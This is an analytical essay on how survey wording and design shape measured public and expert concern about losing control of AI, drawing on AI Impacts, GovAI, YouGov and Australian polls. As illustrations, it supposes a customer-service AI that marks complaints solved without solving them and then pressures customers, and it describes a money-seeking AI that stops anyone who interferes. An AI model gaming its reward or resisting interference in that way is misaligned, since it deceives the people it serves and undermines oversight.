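AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, has come closest to testing whether mentioning loss of control changes the answers. In 2022 it randomly gave researchers different versions of a question about extinction. It asked some how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity, or leave people without power in a way that was about as lasting and as bad. It asked others for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome.

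Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't logically be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% for AI in general and 10% for failure to control it. The post calls this weird and suggests it might be a fluke, since different people answered each version and the median was close to the divide between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%. Only 149 researchers answered one version and 162 the other.

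The same thing happened in 2023. The 1,321 researchers whose question didn't mention control gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, while the 661 whose question did gave a median of 10% and an average of 19.4%. Given how widely the answers varied, a difference that large between the averages would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. So mentioning the failure to control AI probably did raise the estimates, though by less than the doubled median suggests. Many researchers chose round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a modest shift in the answers was enough to move the median from one to the other. The share who gave at least 10% was 51% for the version about control and somewhere between 41% and 50% for the others.

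The narrower question may get a higher answer because naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine, as it may have done for the Americans who worried more about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause. The phrasing may also explain it. Researchers who were asked about "human inability to control" AI causing extinction may have taken the inability as given and estimated only how likely it is to end in extinction, leaving out the chance that people keep control.

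A third version, new in 2023, limited the question about AI in general to the next 100 years. Its median was also 5%, and its average was slightly lower at 14.4%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project tested its questions by having people talk aloud as they took the survey, and that it deliberately asks about the same topics in several ways. The project ran another round in 2024, but the FAQ lists those results as "coming soon".

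These were specialists, and most of the public know far less about what "inability to control" might involve. The effect could be larger among people with vaguer views, or it could reverse if the phrase reminded them of a film they found silly.

### "AI", "robots" and "automation"

The name of the technology can change what people picture. For its 2019 report, GovAI randomly assigned each of 2,000 Americans one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications used it. The term made a clear difference for every application except social robots that interact with people. The difference was largest for industrial robots, followed by Google Search. Respondents who saw "automation" selected about one more application on average than those who saw "AI".

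A second experiment in the same survey found no such difference. GovAI asked people whether they agreed that a technology needed careful management, calling it "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". The answers were nearly the same for all three terms. But 82% of Americans agreed, over half of them totally, so there was little room for the wording to raise agreement.

The survey did find less support when it described a more capable system. Support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI, a difference much larger than the margin of error of 0.04. But the same people answered both questions, so they may have noticed the contrast and reacted to it.

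GovAI also asked whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, and varied the time frame in the question. Respondents gave about the same answers whether the question specified 10, 20 or 50 years or no time frame at all. People may not have distinct opinions about 2040 and 2070.

These results predate the current chatbots, and "AI" now brings chatbots to mind far more than it did then. But two terms can probably still refer to quite different machines without changing the answer to a vague question. If a poll gets the same percentage for "AI" and "robots", that doesn't show that people pictured the same thing.

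### Attempts to name the scenario

To test the effect of wording directly, researchers would ask one group a general question about losing control of AI and ask other groups the same question with a scenario added. No published experiment seems to have done this with the public, though a few come close.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* compares statements about AI in general with statements about *sentient* AI, from two separate surveys in 2023. People were more concerned about sentient AI, but part of that concern was for the machines, since some of the statements were about people mistreating AI. Sentience is also different from having aims of one's own.

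*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment on the use of AI for taxes, welfare and bail. Some participants read only about AI's benefits. Others also read about a problem, such as the government's dependence on AI or the difficulty of assessing or contesting what it does. The researchers then measured how much control participants felt they had, and expected it to be lower when the text mentioned a problem. One of the scenarios, dependence, is therefore named, but in a text participants read before the question. "Control" here also means citizens' influence over public decisions, which people may feel they lack even if officials have the AI under control.

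GovAI's survey had separate questions about problems with "value alignment" and "critical AI systems failure", which roughly correspond to misalignment and malfunction. On average, Americans put the chance that the first would affect large numbers of people in the United States at 60%, and the second at 55%. The survey had no general question about losing control of AI, so the results can't show whether people answering such a question would have misalignment or malfunction in mind.

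### A test with four wordings

The experiment that is missing would be simple to run. A pollster randomly divides respondents into four groups and asks each group how likely one of these statements is to come true:

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| General | Within the next 20 years, people will lose control of AI. |
| Autonomous goals | Within the next 20 years, people will lose control of AI because it pursues aims of its own. |
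| Misuse | Within the next 20 years, people will lose control of AI because criminals get hold of it. |
| Failure to govern | Within the next 20 years, people will lose control of AI because laws come too late. |

Everyone chooses from "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely", "not at all likely" and "not sure". Asking about likelihood keeps severity out of the answer, and a separate question can cover how bad it would be. The statement should come before any other question about AI, so that no earlier question suggests a scenario. Half of the people who see the general version could then explain what they had in mind. Each of the other three scenarios would need another group of respondents.

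Suppose 50% of people call the general statement likely, and 30% do when it mentions AI with its own aims. Anyone who believes the specific statement should also believe the general one, so at most 30% expect AI with its own aims to escape control. At least 20% must have called the general statement likely while thinking of something else, or of nothing in particular. If naming a cause makes an event seem more likely, as it seems to have done for AI researchers, the 30% is too high. The calculation would fail only if naming the scenario put people off, for instance because it sounded like science fiction.

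If the longer statement got the higher percentage, that would be another example of the conjunction fallacy, and the general item would be missing people who find the scenario plausible once someone mentions it. Equal percentages would be the hardest result to interpret, because both groups might have pictured the same thing or the second group might have ignored the extra words. Only the written explanations could help to tell which.

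The groups need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 45%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people in each group must be about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because the 0.05 is squared, detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many people.

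Two complications raise the number of people needed. Comparing the general version with each of the other three creates three chances of a false result, so a careful pollster would use a stricter threshold, such as a third of 5%. Pollsters also weight their samples, counting some respondents more than others to match the population, which makes the results less precise. The weights in YouGov's August 2025 survey had a standard deviation of 0.851. Under a standard approximation, a survey with those weights needs 1 + 0.851², or about 1.72, times as many people as an unweighted one.

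| Assumptions | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, no weighting | 1,560 | 6,240 |
| Three comparisons, no weighting | 2,080 | 8,320 |
| One comparison, weighted | 2,690 | 10,760 |
| Three comparisons, weighted | 3,590 | 14,360 |

A pollster could skip the weighting, since random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the result would describe the people in the sample and might not hold for the whole country. The experiment would fit into an ordinary poll if it only had to detect a larger difference, such as 50% versus 40%, which takes about 385 people per group, or 1,540 in total, for a single unweighted comparison. Even the largest version in the table needs fewer people than the 20,810 whom YouGov asked about the end of the human race on 3 April 2023.

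## Do people separate loss of control from their other worries?

People separate loss of control from their other worries to some extent. When Americans and Australians rate a list of AI dangers, they rate some much higher than others, so they don't treat them all as the same. But people who worry a lot about one danger tend to worry about the rest too, and surveys so far provide little evidence on whether loss of control is a distinct worry.

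### Telling two worries apart

Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure stays distinct from measures of different things. For example, children who read badly get low marks on a maths test made up of long word problems, however good their arithmetic is. If the marks match the results of a reading test almost exactly, the maths test lacks discriminant validity.

A survey question about loss of control could fail in the same way. If people's answers to it correlate as strongly with their answers about AI scams as with their answers about AI that resists shutdown, a high score would show that someone is uneasy about AI, but not that they are worried about control in particular.

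A correlation measures how closely the answers to two questions move together. It is 0 if high answers to one question don't go with higher or lower answers to the other, and 1 if the answers rise and fall together perfectly. Factor analysis uses all the correlations among a set of questions to find how few underlying influences, called factors, could produce them.

For example, suppose two pollsters each ask how concerned people are about AI scams, AI-generated fake videos, AI that resists shutdown and AI that pursues its own aims. Scams and fake videos are a pair, since both are misuse, and the other two are a pair about autonomous goals. The numbers here are invented:

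| | Correlation within each pair | Correlation between the pairs | Variation due to the largest factor | Variation due to the next factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| Poll B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 48% | 38% |

In Poll A, one general worry about AI can explain the pattern. In Poll B, people's concern about misuse is almost unrelated to their concern about autonomous goals, so the analysis produces two factors. The correlations are regular enough to work out the simplest version of the method, principal component analysis, by hand. In Poll B, each question's correlations with all four questions, including itself, add up to 1 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.9, so the first factor explains 1.9 ÷ 4, or about 48%, of the variance in answers. Subtracting the correlations with the other pair instead of adding them gives 1.5, so the second factor explains about 38%.

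The largest factor accounts for nearly half the variation even in Poll B, where people clearly separate the two kinds of worry. So a factor this large doesn't by itself show that people have only one worry.

### Sixteen worries and one large factor

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans about 16 concerns. Participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *Study Report*).

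Misinformation ranked highest, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. These three averaged between 3.0 and 3.2, and all involve people using AI against other people. The item closest to loss of control by name, "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", ranked seventh, averaging between 2.5 and 2.7. Superintelligence ranked 13th, ahead of only low-quality content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems. The gap between the top three and ceding control is too large to be due to chance, but many of the items in the middle are too close together to rank reliably.

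The two items closest to loss of control, ceding control and superintelligence, both measure it imperfectly. The study defined ceding control as automated AI running more and more of society, which leaves humans with less say. That is closer to dependence on AI than to AI pursuing its own goals, and the examples in the longer description were software that chooses adverts and videos. The short definition of superintelligence describes an AI that surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, but not its goals. The longer description first gives an example of concentrated power, in which someone uses a superintelligence to control the world. Straight after that comes a textbook case of misalignment, in which an AI told to make as much money as possible stops anyone who might interfere. Only the 203 participants who saw the longer descriptions read these examples.

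The longer descriptions raised concern by an average of 0.14 points across all 16 items, which could be due to chance. Travis M. takes this as reassurance that extra detail doesn't skew such surveys. But a rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3 points. The average could also hide a larger change in a single item. A researcher would have to compare the two groups on the superintelligence item alone to learn whether people worry more about superintelligence once they know it might resist them.

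In the factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in the answers. Every concern correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average. These results are nearly the same fact, though Travis M. presents them as two tests that both point to an overall level of concern about AI. If all 16 items correlated with one another at exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or about 51% of the variation.

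Factor analysis could easily miss a separate worry about control when one factor is that large. Suppose the items on ceding control and superintelligence correlated at 0.7 with each other and at 0.48 with everything else. By the same method, the largest factor would still account for 51% of the variation. The factor that set those two items apart would account for about 4%, compared with about 3% for most of the remaining factors. Few people would notice such a small difference on a chart. A survey needs several questions about control, not two among 16, to give factor analysis a fair chance of detecting a separate worry.

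An average correlation of 0.48 doesn't suggest that people confuse the dangers either. If two ratings correlate at 0.48, one accounts for only 23% of the variation in the other (0.48²). But single ratings are noisy, since a person might choose 2 today and 3 tomorrow, and noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. Researchers correct for this by dividing by the square root of the two ratings' reliabilities multiplied together, where reliability is the share of the variation that isn't noise:

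corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If both ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.60, and the worries are related but distinct. If both have a reliability of 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.87, and many researchers would start to doubt that the two questions measure different things. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help show how noisy the ratings are, but Clearer Thinking asked about each of the 16 concerns only once.

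### A belief about AI or a habit of answering

The large factor may reflect a real belief. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to worry about scams, jobs and loss of control. So does someone who thinks AI companies will release anything that makes money. Such people's ratings of these worries would correlate even if they could easily explain how a scam differs from a runaway agent.

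But the factor could also arise because some people pick one answer, such as "moderately concerned", early in the survey and keep repeating it. All 16 questions used the same scale, with more concern always at the same end, so this habit would produce positive correlations even among people who had never thought about AI. Others may give high ratings to almost any danger because they worry a lot in general.

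Participants didn't rate every concern alike, so habit can't fully explain their answers. They were much less concerned about AI suffering than about anything else on the list. When asked more generally about AI's effects, 43% were more concerned for society than for their own lives, while only 2% were more concerned for themselves. More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about inequality (correlation −0.22) and bias (−0.16), but politics made no noticeable difference to the other 14 concerns.

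People may also treat the two items about control differently, though the evidence is weak. Spiritual people were slightly more concerned about superintelligence (a correlation of 0.20), while concern about ceding control did not correlate notably with any trait in the study. But Travis M. lists only correlations above 0.15, so the real difference could be tiny.

Still, a habit can affect answers without making them identical. A person might start from their usual point on the scale, then move up for scams and down for AI suffering. Their ratings would differ between items but still mostly reflect where they started.

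Reversing some of the questions would help to separate people's beliefs from their answering habits. A survey could ask how *confident* people are that engineers will always be able to shut AI down, on the same kind of scale. People with a general fear of AI should rate this low and the other items high, while people who answer by habit would rate them all similarly.

Researchers could also ask about dangers unrelated to AI, such as earthquakes. If concern about earthquakes correlated with concern about AI scams as strongly as concern about job losses did, the factor wouldn't be about AI. This seems worth checking because a quarter of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity.

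Another approach is to compare the public with experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* asked US voters and experts to rate 18 risks in October 2023, with each risk on its own page and in random order. If the experts' ratings of different risks correlated as strongly as the voters' did, it would be harder to attribute the correlations to people not knowing how the risks differ. Because everyone rated likelihood and impact separately, researchers could also look for people who put both sliders in the same place on every page.

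### The order of worries in Australia

Australians ranked the dangers very differently. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, run by Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues at the University of Queensland, asked 1,141 adults in early 2024 about 14 possible harms. Respondents were most concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and not aligned with human values. Job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures of critical infrastructure also ranked high. Surveillance and biased decisions ranked lowest.

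In the Clearer Thinking study, authoritarian control, which includes mass surveillance, came third, and the item that covered misaligned AI came 13th. The countries and dates differ, but the wording probably matters more. Someone who thinks only of faulty software can rate "Unsafe, untrustworthy and not aligned" highly, because it combines three concerns. Clearer Thinking asked about regimes suppressing freedom "on a massive scale", which sounds much worse than AI helping with surveillance. It also called its misalignment item "superintelligence", which some participants may have found far-fetched. So neither first place nor 13th shows how much people worry about AI with its own aims compared with their other worries.

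A more recent Australian poll shows people separating extinction from a general dislike of AI. In October 2025, the pollster Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 adults by text message. It found that 69% of women and 61% of men thought AI creates more problems than it solves, but only 25% of all respondents believed it presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. More than a third of respondents must therefore have thought AI does more to create problems than solve them without believing in that risk.

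The newest round of the Queensland survey, which polled 933 Australians in 2025, also asked people to weigh the risk of catastrophe against benefits. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

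These answers are more informative than a concern rating because people had to give something up, if only hypothetically. But neither a "catastrophe" nor extinction has to involve losing control of AI. In the same survey, 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology, and only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. Someone could want a ten-year delay because they distrust the companies, without believing that AI could have aims of its own.

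### Is AI scarier than technology?

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 American citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. About 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 45% when it asked about AI a month later.

AI is a technology, so the figure for the broader question should be at least as high. It should arguably be much higher, since nuclear weapons are also a technology and more Americans worry about them than about AI.

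The four-point gap could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about five points. But more people were unsure about AI (18%) than about technology (about 14%). Among those who gave an opinion, 55% were concerned about AI and 48% about technology, a wider gap that makes the result look odder.

The most likely explanation is that "technology" makes people think of phones. The same survey asked about smartphones, television, social media, sleep and attention spans, which are hard to connect with human extinction. Researchers therefore can't assume that answers to the broad question include worry about AI. A general question about losing control of AI could have the same problem.

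The survey also shows that people can tell technology worries apart when politicians argue about them. Democrats were 36 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology's effect on the environment and 26 points more likely to be concerned about discrimination, while Republicans were 12 points more likely to be concerned about moral values. These gaps couldn't run in opposite directions if people gave every item the same answer. But comparing liberals and conservatives can't show whether people distinguish ceding control from scams, because neither worry had a notable link with politics in the Clearer Thinking study.

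### Do people already have a view?

People can separate loss of control from their other worries only if they have some view about it. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many Americans gave different answers to the same political questions from one interview to the next, as if at random. He concluded that many of these answers were "non-attitudes", given by people who had no real opinion on the question.

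Poll results can look stable even when many of the answers are random. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 300 always say they are concerned about losing control of AI, 300 always say they aren't, and 400 toss a coin. Every poll will find about 50% concerned, but about 200 people will change their answer between one poll and the next.

Stable national figures are weak evidence of settled views. According to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026), the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that 65% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 64% in March 2026 and 52% in 2024. The rise since 2024 is too large for random answers alone to explain, so at least some people have responded to events. The figure may have barely changed since March because people have made up their minds, or because equal numbers changed their minds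 in each direction. To find out, pollsters would need to interview the same people twice.

Some signs suggest that people do have views. In the Clearer Thinking study, 74% of participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, and Travis M. suggests that the longer descriptions changed little because people had already made up their minds. Participants may also have skimmed the descriptions. In YouGov's survey on technology, about 6% of people who had worked in the technology industry were unsure whether a technology would end the human race, compared with 14% of all respondents. Yet 43% of those with industry experience were concerned, about the same as the 41% of all respondents. If concern came mainly from uninformed guesses, it should have been lower among people with experience.

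People who have no view on a statement tend to agree with it whatever it says, because agreeing is polite or takes less effort than thinking of an objection. This tendency, called agreement bias, could have inflated the 70% agreement with "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" in the German government's poll.

Some people may agree with a statement whatever it says. A pollster can check for this by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, "I am confident that AI will remain controllable". Suppose 70% of one half say they fear AI could become uncontrollable, and 45% of the other half agree with the opposite. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would agree with both statements if asked both. At most 55% would then express the fear consistently.

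People in Roy Morgan's survey could simply say yes to the claim that AI presents a risk of human extinction, but only 25% did. Agreement bias may have raised that figure a little, but it didn't make most people say yes.

Pollsters can also avoid it by asking people to choose between two statements, so that neither answer is a "yes". When Australians in the Queensland survey had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. But those figures add up to 100%, so people with no view had to pick a side as well.

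### Likely, but not a priority

In the poll of American voters that Jain reports, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. If the 27% really believed this, one might expect them to care about AI far more than other voters do.

Roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so even this small difference may not be real.

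This is the best evidence here that many people say extinction is likely without the thought affecting them much. But they may still mean it. A family in San Francisco can be sure that a major earthquake is coming and still vote based on the cost of childcare. People also choose their top political issues partly by what politicians can do about them and where the parties disagree. Someone who thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to rank it first.

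Opinions that seem not to matter can also start to matter quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Most Americans opposed ending Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls didn't show how much overturning it would hurt the Republican Party until the court did so in 2022. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Americans had been arguing about abortion for half a century, so most already knew what they thought. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits The Argument, said in the same discussion that people are still forming their opinions about AI and that "nothing is stable or stagnant".

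The pattern also appears outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, even though around 60% say in various polls that they are concerned about losing control of it. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. If so, some people may believe in the danger but push it out of their minds. But the paper also cites research in which the public considers catastrophe from AI unlikely, which would make the low ranking less surprising.

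Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that people separate extinction from what AI might do to their jobs or their children, at least when someone asks them to act. If they had only one vague unease about AI, it shouldn't matter much which danger a message described.

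## Do these questions measure concern about misalignment?

Nobody has shown that these questions measure concern about misalignment. People who see AI as dangerous are more likely to support slowing it down, and reading about an autonomous AI makes people see AI as slightly more harmful. But nearly all the studies behind these findings measured a general sense of danger, so people thinking about scams or careless companies could have produced the same results.

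Before treating the result of a loss-of-control item as concern about misalignment, a researcher would want it to pass four tests:

1. Respondents who say they are worried mostly picture an AI acting on aims that nobody intended.
2. Their answers differ from their answers about misuse.
3. Their answers change when they learn that an AI is more autonomous, or less.
4. Their answers predict support for measures aimed at misalignment, such as making companies prove they can shut a system down. They should predict this better than support for other measures, such as longer sentences for voice-cloning fraud.

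### How 60% can mean 3.5% or 31.5%

The first test matters most because a single percentage combines people who pictured different things. To get the share who agree with a statement, multiply the share of people picturing each scenario by the agreement rate among them, then add up the results:

share who agree = sum over scenarios of (share picturing it × agreement rate among them)

Suppose a pollster asks people in two towns whether AI could become uncontrollable. All the numbers here are invented:

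| What people picture | Agreement rate in both towns | Town A: share picturing it | Town A: adds to total | Town B: share picturing it | Town B: adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 50% | 20% | 10.0 | 15% | 7.5 |
| Misuse | 60% | 25% | 15.0 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Concentrated power | 60% | 15% | 9.0 | 5% | 3.0 |
| Failure to govern | 80% | 20% | 16.0 | 5% | 4.0 |
| Dependence | 50% | 5% | 2.5 | 10% | 5.0 |
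| Autonomous goals | 70% | 5% | 3.5 | 45% | 31.5 |
| Nothing in particular | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 60.0 | 100% | 60.0 |

In both towns, 60% of people agree, and those who picture the same thing agree at the same rate in either town. But only 3.5% of people in Town A are worried about an AI with aims of its own, compared with 31.5% in Town B.

Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose the people in Town A who had nothing in particular in mind read about rogue agents and start to picture those. The total rises only from 60% to 63%, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance in a poll of 1,000 people, but worry about autonomous goals triples to 10.5%. If the same number of people had switched from picturing slow lawmakers, the total would fall to 59%, and worry about autonomous goals would still triple.

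The table is designed for people who picture only one thing. Someone who pictures a criminal releasing an agent that then escapes belongs in two rows, so a real study would need a rule for classifying such answers.

### When is a malfunction really misalignment?

Nobody knows what the shares in the table are for the questions pollsters use. The closest real figure is from Pew, which sorted the reasons given by 9% of worried Americans under "AI taking over", but Pew hadn't asked them about control.

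Even if every respondent explained their answer, a researcher would have to decide which explanations count as concern about misalignment. Suppose a phone company rewards an AI customer-service agent for every complaint it closes, and the agent learns to mark complaints as solved without solving them. A customer would say the system is broken, while an AI researcher would call it misaligned because it does very well at something the company never wanted. If the agent had instead sent a refund to the wrong account after misreading a digit, both would call it a malfunction.

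Some definitions of alignment are broad enough to cover both cases. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". A system that sends your refund to a stranger isn't doing that reliably. By this definition, most people who fear malfunction are worried about misalignment. That makes the first test much easier to pass but less informative, because it no longer distinguishes a faulty scanner from a system that works against its owners.

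It could help to follow up by asking respondents what would happen if somebody fixed the problem. If the company repairs the software that reads account numbers, the refunds will go to the right people. But if it takes away the agent's power to mark complaints as solved, the agent might start persuading customers to withdraw them. A respondent who expects the problem to come back in another form is describing something close to misalignment, whatever word they use.

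If half the worried people in Town A's malfunction row gave such answers, the share worried about misalignment would rise from 3.5% to 8.5%. Researchers could report both figures and let readers choose between them.

### Do answers about control differ from answers about misuse?

In the German government's 2023 survey, people who expected AI to spread more misinformation were much more likely to fear that it will become uncontrollable. Cremaschi and colleagues analysed the survey with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict others. According to the model, 56% of people who strongly agreed that AI will spread more misinformation also strongly agreed that they feared AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 19% of people who strongly disagreed with the misinformation statement.

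That is weak evidence, because a person can sensibly hold both worries. A bigger problem is that answers to the item also correlate strongly with an opinion that has little to do with control. Among people who strongly rejected the idea that AI will make everyday life easier, 64% strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly accepted it. That gap is slightly larger than the one for misinformation. Some of these people may have concluded after careful thought that AI is both useless and uncontrollable, but many probably just dislike it.

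American voters distinguish misuse from catastrophe to some extent. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* grouped risks if voters' ratings of them correlated above 0.5. Misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons, formed one group, and catastrophic risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, formed another. Experts' ratings produced the same two groups.

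But voters also connected risks that experts treated as more independent. Voters' estimates of the likelihood of misuse correlated with their estimates for geopolitical dangers such as war between great powers, which in turn correlated with their estimates for catastrophe. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI, a war to follow and civilisation to collapse would give such answers, even if they didn't expect any AI to have aims of its own. The cut-off for linking two risks, a correlation of 0.5, is also arbitrary.

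Neither study compared a question about control with one about misuse while adjusting for people's general opinion of AI. The second test requires that comparison because Americans' worries about AI share a single large factor.

### Does it matter how autonomous the AI is?

If people fear an AI with its own aims, they should worry more after reading about an AI that acts independently. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and searches for information.

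Some participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, it switched itself on, decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing maths, and kept reading for a long time. Others read that Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until it was needed for a new calculation. In some experiments, participants read either that Corion was sentient, meaning it could sense and feel, and enjoyed the breeze, or that it wasn't sentient. These descriptions replaced the ones about independence or were added to them.

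Everyone then read about Corion's day at work, in which the boss blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", and said whether they supported bans on several kinds of advanced AI.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are rough conversions from the published statistics.

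| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | No clear effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Not tested | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

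Autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time, but only slightly. In the first experiment, the description raised people's rating of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100, but perceived harm by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. One would expect a small effect, because the questions were about AI in general and an assistant that reads about the wind doesn't seem very threatening. Still, Corion dropped its assigned work to pursue a goal of its own, which is a harmless case of misalignment.

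The effect was weakest in the fourth experiment, which was the largest, and it was only just statistically significant there (p = 0.043).

The results for sentience are harder to interpret. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion could feel also rated it 37 points more autonomous, although the description covered only its senses and emotions. In the third and fourth experiments, participants learned about each trait separately, and sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience may seem threatening when people assume that a machine with feelings also makes its own decisions.

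People give a different impression when researchers ask them directly. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Those who agreed may have assumed such systems would also be independent. Or people may be bad at predicting how a fact would change their opinion, which is a reason to prefer experiments.

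An older comparison of two polls suggests the same thing as the Corion results. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, report that 48% expected this in Rethink Priorities' poll that April. They suspect that Monmouth's description made it easier to imagine a hostile machine. But their poll also offered more answer options and recruited people differently, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

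None of this directly tests what a question about losing control measures. The Corion questions asked about harm, and the New York University experiment asked about control but varied how human-like the language was, not how autonomous the AI was. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents that an AI acts only on instructions and the rest that it chooses its own next steps, then ask everyone how worried they are about losing control. If the first half were just as worried, their worry would probably be about something other than the AI's aims.

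The participants in the Corion experiments also came from Prolific, so their average answers may not match the public's. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* put the same questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 recruited through Ipsos, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on some questions.

### What do worried people want governments to do?

The AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute has run since 2021, shows the clearest link between worry and policy. It includes four statements about the threat from AI. The averages are from 1,099 American adults who rated each statement in 2023 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

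| Statement | Share who agreed | Average in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% (2023) | 3.9 |
| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally" | 51% (2021) | 4.4 |
| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA" | 69% (2021) | 4.9 |
| "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" | 65% (2021) | 5.1 |

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) averaged the four answers into one measure of perceived risk and used it to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Among people with similar demographics and similar trust in governments, companies and AI, those whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher rated their support for the bans about one point higher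 on the seven-point scale.

None of the four statements mentions control or gives a cause for the harm. A person who expects AI to take their job could agree with the last three and want the same bans. So the result may not reflect concern about misalignment, even though it seems to pass the fourth test. People worried about misalignment do ask for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, among other measures. Bullock and colleagues explain the result by saying Americans worry that AI "could make critical errors and harm individuals". The statements don't mention errors either, so the researchers supplied that scenario themselves, as respondents have to.

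The AIMS survey includes questions about control, but the answers give conflicting impressions. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the survey, reports that only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. The second question sets a much higher standard and is about companies, which many people distrust for other reasons.

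Bullock and colleagues measured trust in the industry by averaging answers to the question about creators with answers to two others, on trust in AI companies and whether they put safety before profits. People who trusted the industry more were somewhat less keen on slowing AI down, but trust had no clear link with support for bans once the analysis included perceived risk. Because the question about creators was only a third of the measure, these results can't show what distrust of the creators' *control* predicts by itself. The data are public, so another researcher could test this.

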